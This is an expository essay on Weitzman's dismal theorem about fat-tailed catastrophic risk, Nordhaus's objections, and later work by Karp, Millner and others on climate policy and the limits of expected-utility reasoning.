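# Does the dismal theorem demand unlimited concern for every speculative catastrophe?

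## The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's objection

The dismal theorem is a result in the economics of catastrophic risk about dangers whose probabilities people must estimate from limited evidence. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, circulated it in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007) and published a revised version in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If nobody knows how widely outcomes can vary, and consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption has no upper limit. The case for guarding against disaster can then outweigh everything else in an economic analysis. Weitzman's main example was climate change.

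William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. In that paper and a later one, he also argued that the same reasoning would require unlimited concern about killer asteroids and any number of other imaginable disasters.

### Utility, willingness to pay and tails

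Economists usually analyse risky choices with expected utility theory. They attach a number, called utility, to each level of consumption, multiply it by the probability of ending up at that level, and add up the results. The choice with the higher sum is the better one.

Suppose a person consumes 100 units a year, and her utility from consuming C units is −1/C. She faces a 1 percent chance of dropping to 50 units. Her expected utility is −(0.99/100 + 0.01/50) = −0.0101, the same as she would get from 99.01 units for certain. She would therefore give up as much as about 0.99 units to eliminate the risk, roughly twice her average loss of 0.5. This amount is her willingness to pay, the most that a person or a society would give up to remove or reduce a risk.

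She pays the extra because a unit of consumption is worth more to her when she has little. Marginal utility, the extra welfare from one more unit, is 1/C² in this example, so it is four times as high at 50 units as at 100. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, accepts that diminishing marginal utility explains much of people's aversion to large financial risks.

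Her utility function is one of a family with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA utility, which Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, describes as the most widely used family for fitting utility to data. The general formula is

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η), with marginal utility C^(−η).

The parameter η is relative risk aversion. At every level of consumption, a 1 percent fall in consumption raises marginal utility by about η percent. The person above has η = 2, which is also the value Weitzman treats as plausible. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises to infinity for any η above zero, and utility itself falls to minus infinity if η is 1 or more.

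That strongly affects her willingness to pay. If she has a 1 percent chance of falling to 1 unit, rather than to 50, she would give up about 50 units to remove that chance. If she could fall to 0.01 units, she would give up 99. As the bad outcome approaches zero, her willingness to pay approaches everything she has, even if the chance is one in a trillion.

The other ingredient is the shape of the probability distribution far from its centre. In a thin tail, the probability of an outcome falls at least exponentially as the outcome becomes more extreme. The normal distribution has a thin tail. Going from two standard deviations out to four divides the probability by about 700, and going from four to eight divides it by about 50 billion. In a fat tail, the probability falls more slowly than exponentially. The usual example is the Pareto, or power-law, distribution, where each doubling of the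 outcome's size might divide its probability by eight, however far out one goes.

Two probability curves that are similar for ordinary outcomes can give very different probabilities for extreme ones. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a normal and a Pareto curve to the same two probabilities for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. The chance of 12°C or more was about 3 in 10 billion on the normal curve and 8 in 1,000 on the Pareto curve.

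Uncertainty about which of these curves is correct is structural uncertainty, which means not knowing the parameters of the distribution itself. A gambler faces it when he throws a die of unknown weighting, because he doesn't know the odds of each result as he would with a fair die.

### From a bell curve to an infinite expectation

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future some two centuries away. Call present consumption 1 and future consumption C, after subtracting all damage. Weitzman works with the natural logarithm, Y = ln C. A value of Y = 0 means no change, Y = −2.3 means the loss of nine tenths of consumption, and Y goes to minus infinity as consumption goes to zero. In these terms marginal utility is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls. The quantity he follows is the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one extra, certain unit in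 the future. It equals

E[M] = β · E[e^(−ηY)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average and β is a discount factor for impatience.

Start with the easy case, in which Y follows a normal distribution and people know both its mean μ and its standard deviation s. The average then has a well-known finite value:

E[e^(−ηY)] = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

With η = 2 and μ = 0, this is exp(2s²), which is 1.02 when s is 0.1, 7.4 when s is 1, and about 66 million when s is 3. It rises so steeply that even a small chance of a large s could dominate the average, and most of the theorem follows from this.

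Now suppose people have to infer s from n past observations of Y. In Bayesian statistics, they start with a prior, a distribution that expresses their beliefs before seeing the data, and revise it with each observation. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means stronger prior knowledge that s is not huge. Each observation multiplies the weight on any large s by about 1/s, because a wider bell curve is lower in the middle, where the observations lie. After n observations, the weight on large values of s falls as s^(−(n+k)). So n + k measures the combined amount of evidence and prior knowledge, both of which make a large s less likely. But for any finite n + k, the weight falls only as a power of s.

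The next step is to average the normal curve over all the values that s might have. The result is a different curve, Student's t-distribution, whose density is proportional to

[1 + (y−μ)² / (nν)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where ν is the variance of the observed sample. Near the centre it looks almost exactly like a bell curve, provided n is large. Far from the centre it falls in proportion to |y|^(−(n+k)), which is a fat tail. Nobody had to assume the fat tail, since it came from a thin-tailed curve and ignorance of one parameter.

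Marginal utility grows exponentially along this tail, while the probability density shrinks only polynomially. Let x = −Y, so that a larger x is a worse disaster. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, each level of disaster contributes to the average, E[M], in proportion to e^(2x) · x^(−10). This is about 0.002 at x = 5, where consumption is 0.7 percent of today's, 0.05 at x = 10, and 23,000 at x = 20. The contribution shrinks until x reaches (n + k)/η, which is 5 here, and then grows without limit. The area under the curve is therefore infinite, and so is E[M].

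The expectation diverges for any η above zero and any finite number of observations. More evidence moves the turning point further out but does not remove it. With n + k = 100, it is at x = 50, where consumption is about 2 × 10^(−22) of today's. Lower risk aversion has the same effect. With η = 0.1 and n + k = 10, the contributions start to rise at x = 100, and they still rise without end.

Weitzman's proof covers any distribution, normal or not, whose spread s people do not know. At a bad outcome that the distribution allows, such as one standard deviation below the mean, marginal utility grows like e^(ηs) as s grows, while the weight on s falls like s^(−(n+k)), so their product goes to infinity. Even a uniform distribution, which excludes anything beyond a fixed number of standard deviations, gives the same result, because nobody knows how large a standard deviation is. The utility function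 need not be CRRA, as long as its relative risk aversion stays above some positive number everywhere.

A prior that falls faster than any power of s would stop the divergence. Weitzman concedes this, but adds that the finite answer then depends on that prior's parameters, which somebody has to supply from strong prior knowledge.

### The floor under consumption and the parameter λ

An infinite price is no use to anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis, so Weitzman puts a floor D under consumption, "D" for death. He ties it to a quantity that economists already estimate, the value of a statistical life, which measures how people trade money against small risks of dying. His VSL-like parameter λ is the same rate of exchange for a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If λ is 100, then people would need extra consumption worth 1 percent of what they have to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.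 The implied floor is

D(λ) = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)),

which for η = 2 is simply 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 100, which is roughly the figure for individual lives, puts the floor at about 1 percent of present consumption. A λ of 1,000 puts it at 0.1 percent.

In these terms, the theorem is that for any given n and k, E[M] goes to infinity as λ goes to infinity. Raising λ lowers the floor and so raises the highest marginal utility that enters the average. At η = 2, that maximum is about 10,000 times today's marginal utility when λ is 100, and about a million times when λ is 1,000.

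With λ fixed, E[M] converges to its true, finite value as observations accumulate, but with the observations fixed, it rises without limit as λ grows. So no amount of evidence makes the answer independent of λ for every λ that a critic might propose, though enough evidence can do so for a particular λ. With η = 2 and a floor at one thousandth of today's consumption, the range where contributions rise lies below the floor once n + k exceeds about 14 (assuming a small sample variance). Weitzman makes the same point in general terms, saying that conventional analysis is safe where n + k is large relative to λ.

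Much of this mathematics predates Weitzman, as he acknowledges. Michael Schwarz proved in his 1999 Stanford dissertation that an unknown scale parameter produces power-law tails of order n + k. John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that the existence of finite expected utility is "fragile" under CRRA, since small changes in distributions or prior information can destroy it. His examples included the normal distribution with unknown variance. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Weitzman with combining the two results and working out their implications for climate economics.

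### What an infinite price means for policy

The theorem is about marginal willingness to pay, the price of the first tiny unit of insurance. It does not imply that society should spend everything it has. Millner reports that Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, made this criticism in 2009, and he gives a short proof that if people can move consumption into the future with certainty, the best amount to move is more than nothing but less than everything.

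Expected marginal utility can be infinite even when the best response is a modest sacrifice. Suppose present consumption is 1, and future consumption is also 1 except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is zero. With η = 2 and no discounting, the expected marginal utility of future consumption is infinite. Yet the best plan is to store only about 3 percent of present consumption, because the store keeps consumption above zero in the worst outcome and so makes marginal utility there finite. If storage were impossible and the society could only pay a fixed price to abolish the risk, it should accept any price short of all its present consumption.

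Much therefore depends on what spending can achieve. Millner doubts that a safe store exists for climate change, where even costly policies leave some chance of disaster, and he shows that total willingness to pay can become infinite too when spending only makes the tail somewhat thinner. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that the theorem contains no policies, and that an infinite expected loss need not affect the choice between them. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, for example, they would have no bearing on how much to spend on asteroid defence, however terrible they were.

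### Nordhaus's simpler version

Nordhaus illustrates the theorem with building codes. Suppose a city bans construction within 100 metres of a fault after considering every earthquake likely to happen once a century, then repeats the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. Usually the recommended distance barely changes, because the rarer earthquakes are not bad enough to make up for their rarity. If the theorem applied, the distance would rise to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settle, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance.

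He then strips out the Bayesian statistics and simply assumes a shape for the tail. Let the probability density of consumption near zero behave like c^a, so that a smaller a means more weight on near-total ruin. (Nordhaus writes k for this exponent, which is not Weitzman's k.) Marginal utility is c^(−η), so each level of consumption contributes c^(a−η) to the average. The area under that curve down to zero is finite only if

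a + 1 > η.

The condition holds when η = 2 and a = 3, since a + 1 = 4 is greater than 2, but fails when η = 3.5 and a = 1, since a + 1 = 2 is less than 3.5. The table shows what happens in each case as the cutoff below which outcomes are ignored falls. The density is (a + 1)c^a for consumption c between 0 and 1.

| Cutoff | η = 2, a = 3 | η = 2.5, a = 1.5 | η = 3.5, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 5.8 | 41 |
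| 0.01 | 2.00 | 11.5 | 1,332 |
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 23.0 | 1.33 million |

The middle column is Nordhaus's own example of a harmless case. He says that expected utility and expected marginal utility are both finite when η = 2.5 and a = 1.5. He is right about expected utility, but a + 1 equals η exactly, and on that boundary expected marginal utility still diverges, though very slowly. This slip does not affect his condition.

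Nordhaus concludes from this condition that fat tails are not enough for the dismal result. The tail has to be very fat, or risk aversion very high. For Weitzman, any η above zero is enough, because he is describing a different tail. Nordhaus's power law is in the level of consumption and Weitzman's is in its logarithm, a difference that Nordhaus himself notes. If the density of c behaves like c^a, then the density of ln c behaves like e^((a+1) ln c), which falls exponentially as ln c goes to minus infinity, so Nordhaus's tail is thin on the logarithmic scale. His result therefore depends on which of two exponentials has the larger exponent, whereas Weitzman's compares an exponential with a power, which the exponential always outgrows.

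The disagreement is therefore over which tail describes the world. Nordhaus's complaint about vocabulary is fair. Weitzman calls a tail fat when its moment-generating function is infinite. For log consumption, that function is the expected marginal utility in the theorem, so calling the tail fat is nearly the same as saying that the theorem applies. Nordhaus calls this tautological. The substance of Weitzman's result is the earlier step, in which ordinary inference from finite data produces such a tail.

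### The objection

Nordhaus's case against taking the theorem as a guide to action contains three separate claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

Nordhaus first claims that infinite disutility has absurd consequences. Under CRRA utility with η above 1, a society would pay unlimited amounts to prevent an infinitesimal probability of zero consumption, which he illustrates with a killer asteroid that $10 trillion could deflect. Real societies do not behave like that, and he would rather treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. His objection is to the utility function, and it would hold even if Weitzman's statistics were beyond criticism, because a known one-in-a-trillion chance of zero consumption produces the same absurdity without fat tails or structural uncertainty. Millner, who reviews the literature on the theorem, ultimately finds the criticisms of its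 fat tails and of its relevance to cost-benefit analysis unconvincing, but he judges the criticism of the utility function to be robust.

Nordhaus also wrote that people who accepted the theorem would probably "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", because there are so many unlikely disasters and each would be infinitely bad. If every danger carries an infinite expected loss, expected utility cannot help anyone decide which to deal with first. The expected loss stays infinite whether they halve the probability of one disaster or ignore it to work on another. By 2010 Nordhaus was using a similar list, which ran from asteroids and "robotic enslavement" to earthquakes and financial meltdowns, only as a reason to pay careful attention to tail events.

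Finally, Nordhaus argues that the theorem ignores learning. A society facing a slow-moving danger can wait, watch how it develops and change course. Weitzman admits that his two-period model leaves no room for this. Nordhaus also finds the model of knowledge too narrow. Besides drawing samples from a distribution, climate scientists use physical principles, expert judgement and several kinds of data, any of which might put an upper limit on the uncertain parameter. In the abstract of *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus hopes to resolve the uncertainties through continued analysis of data and theories, and concludes that no universal rule determines when benefit-cost analysis applies.

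### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman raised the problem of other dangers in the 2007 version, more than a year before Nordhaus's critique. He listed the possible catastrophes he considered serious rivals to climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation. (Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that some people feared a particle collider might create, and that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.) He also asked whether the theorem, taken too literally, would freeze all progress, and said he did not know the full answer.

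In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) called Nordhaus's line about a sea of anxiety "rhetorical excess". He counted about half a dozen serious candidates for catastrophe, rather than infinitely many. He granted that each might deserve a rough estimate of its tail probabilities and a crude calculation of what to do, but argued that this was no reason to skip the calculation for climate change. He accused Nordhaus of arguing by "guilt by association".

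This is logically correct, because an argument that applies to seven dangers is not refuted for one of them by applying to the other six. It is less clear that half a dozen is the correct count. Weitzman chose the dangers on his list because he considers their probabilities non-negligible. But the theorem has no such threshold, and he himself objects when other economists set small and imprecise probabilities to zero.

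Weitzman concedes more on infinite disutility. He agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount to eliminate the tail of climate risk, and he accepts that limiting the utility function or cutting off the distribution removes the infinity. But he denies that this solves the problem, because the resulting finite number may be very large and its size depends on a cutoff that nobody knows how to choose. He reads the infinity as a warning of this dependence. He answers the objection about learning by arguing that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere so slowly that there may be too little time for a correction.

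Weitzman also argues for acting while the experts still disagree. If a policy maker gives even odds to the fat-tailed and thin-tailed accounts, he says, policy should still lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm. Similarly, a homeowner would lean towards buying fire insurance if one adviser called it essential and an equally credible one called it unnecessary. The comparison works for a premium of ordinary size, but it doesn't help decide how large a premium is worth paying, which is where Nordhaus's complaint about unlimited payments applies.

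Weitzman proposes to distinguish the dangers on his list by judging case by case how much people know about each. He thinks n + k is high for asteroids and modified crops and low for climate change. This is a sensible way to rank them, but it works only when λ is finite. In the limit that gives the theorem its name, the expectation is infinite for every n and k, so a well-understood asteroid threat is as bad as poorly understood climate change. To answer the charge that his theorem implies that people should fear everything equally, Weitzman therefore has to accept some bound on how bad the worst outcome can be.

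## Climate change, the case the theorem was written for

Climate change was Weitzman's main example. He estimated that if governments tighten emissions controls only gradually, the world has about a 5 percent chance of warming by more than 10°C within two centuries or so, and about a 1 percent chance of warming by more than 20°C. Nordhaus rejected these estimates and argued from economic history that a collapse in consumption is too unlikely for the theorem to apply. Other economists accepted the mathematics and asked how much people should spend in response to an infinite price.

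### How 22 studies became a 1 percent chance of 20°C

Both of Weitzman's figures start from climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature when the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but said it could not exclude much higher values. The IPCC drew on 22 published studies, each with its own probability distribution. Weitzman took from each study the value that sensitivity had a 5 percent chance of exceeding, and the average of these values was 7°C. From the same material, he estimated by eye that sensitivity had a 1 percent chance of exceeding 10°C.

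He then added a feedback that the studies left out. Warming releases methane and carbon dioxide from permafrost and boggy soils, and these gases cause more warming. The standard formula for climate sensitivity is

S = 1.2 / (1 − f),

where 1.2°C is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide with no feedbacks, and f is the combined strength of the feedbacks. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to f = 0.828, and 10°C to f = 0.88. Torn and Harte had estimated from Antarctic ice cores that the released gases add about 0.067 to f. With that addition, 7°C becomes 11.5°C and 10°C becomes 22.6°C, which Weitzman rounded down to 10°C and 20°C.

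The addition has such a large effect because the denominator is already close to zero. The same addition would raise the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C by only 0.6°C. At a sensitivity of about 18°C it would make the warming infinite, which suggests that the formula stops being useful at some lower sensitivity. Weitzman called his figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that nobody could do much better. Climate scientists have since narrowed the range of sensitivity, so his figures are also out of date.

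Nordhaus objected to the averaging. He gives the example of splitting 10,010 measurements of a quantity whose true mean is zero into a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. The small group gives an upper limit of 0.699 for the mean and the large group gives 0.0196, so the average of the two limits is 0.359. Pooling all the measurements, however, gives 0.0196, because the 10 extra measurements add almost nothing to the 10,000. Averaging percentiles gives a poor study as much influence as a good one, and Nordhaus says it is correct only if every study uses exactly the same data. One of the 22 studies set no upper limit on sensitivity. Weitzman's average would have been infinite if he had used that study's 5 percent point as reported, so he substituted 8.2°C from another part of the IPCC report.

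Nordhaus is right that this is not a sound way to combine evidence. How much error it caused depends on how the studies are related. If they are independent measurements of the same thing, pooling them would greatly shrink the tail. If they are rival accounts, only one of which can be correct, the right method is to average the 22 probability curves. The average would then include a twenty-second of the widest curve's tail, however narrow the other curves are, and the result could be close to Weitzman's. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman conceded that the problem needed a more sophisticated method, but he kept the numbers.

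Nordhaus also proposed an upper limit on the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Antarctic ice shows that temperature and carbon dioxide have risen and fallen together over the last 400,000 years. After an adjustment for the stronger warming near the poles, the correlation implies about 11°C of warming per doubling. This should be an overestimate, because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so Nordhaus suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C.

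The ice records all the carbon dioxide in the air, including any that the warming released, so he has limited sensitivity only in the IPCC's narrower sense. He needs a broader limit, because Weitzman's 20°C is the warming from a doubling of the gases that people emit, including the effect of the gases released as a result. Adding Torn and Harte's feedback gain of 0.067 raises a sensitivity of 12°C to 36°C.

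### Damage at temperatures nobody has seen

Weitzman's more general answer to any limit on temperature was that the theorem is about consumption, and nobody knows how much consumption would remain after 10°C of warming. In a 2011 article he noted that the world was last that warm in the Eocene, which ended about 34 million years ago.

Economists use a damage function to convert warming into lost output. The best-known one is in DICE, Nordhaus's computer model of the economy and the climate, where the share of output that remains after T degrees of warming is 1/(1 + 0.0024T²). Weitzman points out that this makes the loss at 10°C only 19 percent. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With damage that mild, he says, even a fat-tailed distribution of temperature has little effect on policy. He adds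 that Nordhaus intended the formula only for low temperatures.

Weitzman prefers an exponential formula, in which the surviving share of output is exp(−0.0024T²) with the same constant. The two formulas are almost identical up to 5°C, where both give a loss of about 6 percent. At 20°C, DICE's formula leaves 51 percent of output and the exponential one leaves 38 percent. Destroying 99 percent of output takes 44°C of warming with the exponential formula and about 200°C with DICE's. Weitzman admits he cannot prove his version is better, but says nobody can disprove it either, since all the evidence comes from temperatures at which the two formulas give nearly the same results.

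### Economic collapses since 1950

Nordhaus tried to avoid this problem by measuring the tail of consumption directly. He calculated the change in output per person over overlapping ten-year periods for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, which gave 6,543 observations. Output fell by about 15 percent or more in 11 percent of them, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. The worst case was Liberia, which lost 89 percent of its output per person between 1984 and 1994. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq and Afghanistan each lost 70 percent or slightly more. Wars and oil prices explain most of the worst twenty cases. Of the 25 deadliest natural disasters of the period, only the 1978 earthquake in Iran coincided with one of the largest economic declines, and Nordhaus attributes that decline to the revolution and the oil market.

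He then fitted a power law to the declines. The exponent was 4.22 (± 0.16) for all declines above 15 percent and 2.36 (± 0.75) for those above 70 percent. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. He took 3 as a representative value and applied his condition that expected marginal utility is finite if a + 1 > η, where a is the exponent of the probability density and η is risk aversion. The dismal result then requires an η of at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

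There is a mistake in this step. Nordhaus estimated his exponent from the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that consumption falls below some level c. If that probability is proportional to c^b, the density is proportional to c^(b−1). So a is b − 1, and the condition becomes simply

b > η.

The threshold for η is therefore one lower than he states. With his representative value it is 3 instead of 4. (An η of 4 is where expected utility itself would become infinite, but he says he is describing expected marginal utility.)

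The correction changes little for the sample as a whole, because 4.22 is still far above the η of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. It matters a lot for the largest declines, where the threshold is 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, only half a standard error above 2. Nordhaus got a threshold nearly as close, 2.31 (± 0.43), from the 30 largest declines over periods of 5 to 25 years. He acknowledges that overlapping periods make the standard errors too small, and that the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. These data are far too thin to establish the dismal result at η = 2, though they can't rule it out.

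If consumption followed Nordhaus's power law, the exponent would be the same however far into the tail one measured it. Under Weitzman's distribution, which is a power law in the logarithm of consumption, the measured exponent should keep falling as the declines get larger. The drop from 4.22 to 2.36 looks more like Weitzman's version, but it could easily be an accident, since the largest declines all come from one country.

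It is also unclear how much we can learn about a global disaster from national ones. Nordhaus argues that national disasters raise the same issues of adaptation, conflict and outside help, and he doubts that climate damage could match the economic stress of the Second World War or prolonged civil strife. But a ruined country can import food, receive aid and send its people abroad, while the world as a whole cannot, so the national data understate the global risk. They may also overstate it, because collapses in different countries rarely coincide, and world output per person did not fall by anything like 15 percent in any decade of the period. None of the 188 countries had warmed by 10°C. Weitzman argued that climate change is not an ordinary calamity, and the test is good evidence only that ordinary calamities do not produce a dismal tail.

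### An infinite price and a finite bill

Even if the tail is as bad as Weitzman feared, an infinite price for the first tiny unit of protection is compatible with finite total spending. Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, gives an example in which consumption a century from now will be the same as today's with 95 percent probability and zero with 5 percent probability. With η = 2, the best amount to set aside is 13 percent of present consumption if people discount future welfare by 1 percent a year, 21 percent if they discount it by 0.1 percent, and 22 percent if they don't discount it at all. Whatever the probability of disaster, the best amount could never exceed half, because setting aside more would leave the present poorer than the future even in the worst case.

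The best amount to set aside also shrinks as the disaster becomes less likely, though slowly. When the probability p is small, η is 2 and there is no discounting, the solution to Karp's problem is approximately (p/4)^(1/3). Dividing the probability by 1,000 divides the amount by only 10. A one-in-a-trillion chance of zero consumption justifies setting aside about 0.006 percent of present consumption, which is a lot for so remote a danger but far from unlimited.

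Karp uses the same example to argue against Weitzman's suggestion that catastrophic risk makes the debate over discounting secondary. When people discount future welfare by more than about 0.74 percent a year, the best amount to set aside is more sensitive to the discount rate than to the probability of catastrophe.

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, agree that the best amount is finite where Weitzman's price is the right tool. More generally, they say, one has to consider the marginal utility of consumption together with the return on the investment in each possible future. A sea wall might yield a good return at 3°C of warming but none at 15°C, when people would need help most. The high marginal utility of consumption at 15°C would then be no reason to build it.

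Weitzman calculates that with η = 2, a VSL-like parameter λ of 1,000 and a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, people would give up as much as 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. (With λ at 100, the same formula gives 33 percent.) With steep damage and a fat tail, the figure approaches 100 percent as λ grows. He adds that this does not mean society should spend 100 percent of consumption on climate change. The right amount depends on what protection costs and how well it works.

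### Millner's reply

The society in Karp's model can store consumption and be certain it will be there in a hundred years. Millner doubts that climate policy offers such certainty, since spending on emissions cuts may only make a catastrophe less likely.

A table in Weitzman's 2011 article shows how much this matters. On his thin-tailed curve, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 cuts the chance of 10°C of warming from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 billion, practically eliminating it. On his fat-tailed curve, the same policy cuts the chance from 3.2 percent to 0.83 percent. The policy shrinks the fat tail but leaves its shape the same, since at almost every concentration in the table, the chance of exceeding 10°C on that curve is about an eighth of the chance of exceeding 5°C.

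Millner therefore asks when expected welfare is finite if people can change only the distribution of warming. Let a now stand for the amount spent on cutting emissions, and let the probability density of warming fall like T^(−g(a)) at high temperatures, so that a larger g(a) means a thinner tail. Let consumption fall like T^(−γ), where γ measures how steeply damage rises. With CRRA utility and η above 1, the loss of utility then grows like T^(γ(η−1)). Multiplied by the density, each temperature contributes T^(γ(η−1)−g(a)) to the expected loss. The sum of these contributions is finite only if

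g(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1).

Millner takes the damage exponent γ = 2 from DICE. He takes the tail from a model by Roe and Baker, which uses the same formula, S = 1.2/(1 − f), and gives f a normal distribution. As f approaches 1, the probability in a narrow band of f is spread over a range of temperatures that widens with S², so the density of S falls like S^(−2). This means g is 2, and the condition for finite expected welfare is 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), or η < 1.5. At η = 2, expected welfare is minus infinity.

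The policy implications depend on whether spending can raise g(a). If spending can raise it enough to satisfy the condition, any policy that does so beats every policy that does not, and the best amount of spending is finite but has a lower limit. In Millner's example, if η is above 1.5 and a doubling of carbon dioxide leaves g at 2, governments should keep carbon dioxide below a doubling.

But in Roe and Baker's model the tail comes from uncertainty about feedbacks, so cutting emissions would not change the tail's exponent unless it stopped the greenhouse effect from strengthening at all. Expected welfare is then minus infinity under every policy. Millner considers ignoring temperatures above some cutoff, finding the best policy, and repeating this with ever higher cutoffs. If the best policy approaches a limit, that limit is spending everything. This is the unlimited demand that Nordhaus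 warned about, and Millner gets it with moderate risk aversion and the damage exponent from Nordhaus's own model.

But the result is sensitive to the exponents. Weitzman's two figures, a 5 percent probability above 10°C and a 1 percent probability above 20°C, imply a g of about 3.3 if a power law connects them. The fat-tailed curve in his 2011 article has a g of about 4. Millner also cites a 2010 estimate by Weitzman that puts γ at about 6.7. The table gives the value η must stay below for expected welfare to be finite.

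| Distribution of warming | g | Limit on η if γ = 2 | Limit on η if γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Baker's feedback model | 2 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Weitzman's 10°C and 20°C figures | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.35 |
| Weitzman's 2011 curve | 4 | 2.5 | 1.44 |

At η = 2, both of Weitzman's distributions give finite welfare with DICE's damage exponent and infinite losses with the steeper one. Nobody has observed damage at these temperatures, so the choice between the two exponents is mostly a matter of judgement.

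Millner also gives a physical reason to doubt the whole calculation. Climate sensitivity determines where the temperature eventually settles, and the higher it is, the longer the climate takes to get there. In a simple model he discusses, warming t years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide cannot exceed a constant times √t, even if sensitivity is infinite, so the distribution of warming on any given date has an upper limit and no fat tail.

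Millner does not think this saves the conventional analysis. DICE and similar models keep consumption above zero at any finite temperature, even one high enough to boil blood. If consumption would really fall to zero at some finite temperature, and there is any chance of that much warming, expected welfare is minus infinity for any η of 1 or more. That argument is valid, but it rests entirely on treating zero consumption as infinitely bad, an assumption he himself rejects.

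### What climate-economy models recommend

Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2015), in *Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk*, put a fat-tailed distribution of climate sensitivity into the DICE model and calculated the optimal carbon tax as uncertainty grew. The tax rose but did not accelerate, as it should have if the dismal theorem governed the result. The same pattern held under a wide variety of alternative assumptions. In a separate paper, *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, they found that the chance to learn about climate sensitivity lowers the optimal level of emissions cuts.

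Weitzman would probably not accept this as a fair test. He argued in 2009 that a simulation should cut off the tail only after including losses of 99 percent of consumption or more. Under DICE's standard damage function, that would mean simulating 200°C of warming. A computer model with a finite range of outcomes also cannot produce an infinite answer. Hwang and colleagues do show, as Weitzman said in 2011, that a fat tail in temperature is not enough by itself to make the recommended tax extremely high.

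In *Climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, Anthoff and Tol (2023) used a different model, FUND. With η = 1 and future welfare discounted at 1 percent a year, the tax that maximised expected welfare was $120 per tonne of carbon in 2010, or about $33 per tonne of carbon dioxide. But they also found evidence that the uncertainty about welfare may have fat tails. Any finite set of simulations has an average, but if the true expectation is infinite, that average will not settle down as the researchers run more simulations, and a tax calculated from it will depend partly on how many they ran.

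Even a much higher carbon tax would cost nowhere near an unlimited sum. Karp cites runs of the DICE model in which Nordhaus lowered the discount rate on future welfare from 1.5 to 0.1 percent a year. The best tax rose from $42 to $102 per tonne of carbon, while income per person in the poorest period fell only from $6,801 to $6,799.

The tail still matters a good deal in calculations that give finite answers. John Quiggin, summarising his article *The importance of 'extremely unlikely' events*, reports that about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from the worst 5 percent of values for climate sensitivity, a range the IPCC calls "extremely unlikely". He points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely in the same sense. Nordhaus calls it weak tail dominance when rare outcomes strongly affect the answer but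 the answer converges as one includes rarer and rarer ones.

Weitzman's own advice was closer to this than to his theorem. He thought governments should be much more reluctant to let greenhouse gases pass 700 parts per million, and he wanted serious research into geoengineering, such as putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, to cool the planet quickly in an emergency. His rough yardstick for the cost of insuring against climate catastrophe was the 3 percent or so of national income that the United States already spent on a clean environment.

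## The hypothetical killer asteroid and the limit on disutility

To show where infinite disutility leads, Nordhaus imagines an asteroid with a tiny chance of hitting the Earth and reducing consumption to zero. Society could deflect it for $10 trillion, about 15 percent of what the world produced in 2010. He points out that under CRRA utility with η above 1, society should pay whether the probability of impact is 10^(−10), 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). The last is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 3.3 million times in a row. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* quotes a later version of the passage, in which the price is "a huge expenditure" and society would spend virtually all of world income.

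### Why the example needs no fat tail

If η = 2, the utility of consumption C is −1/C. With present consumption at 1, paying 15 percent of it lowers utility from −1 to −1.18. Refusing to pay leaves a probability q that C is zero, where utility is minus infinity, so expected utility is also minus infinity for any q above zero.

The asteroid example does not depend on a fat tail or on structural uncertainty, so it is a good argument against CRRA utility but not against Weitzman's statistics.

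Strictly, the theory implies that we should pay only if nothing else could reduce consumption to zero. If a second such danger existed, expected utility would be minus infinity whether or not we paid.

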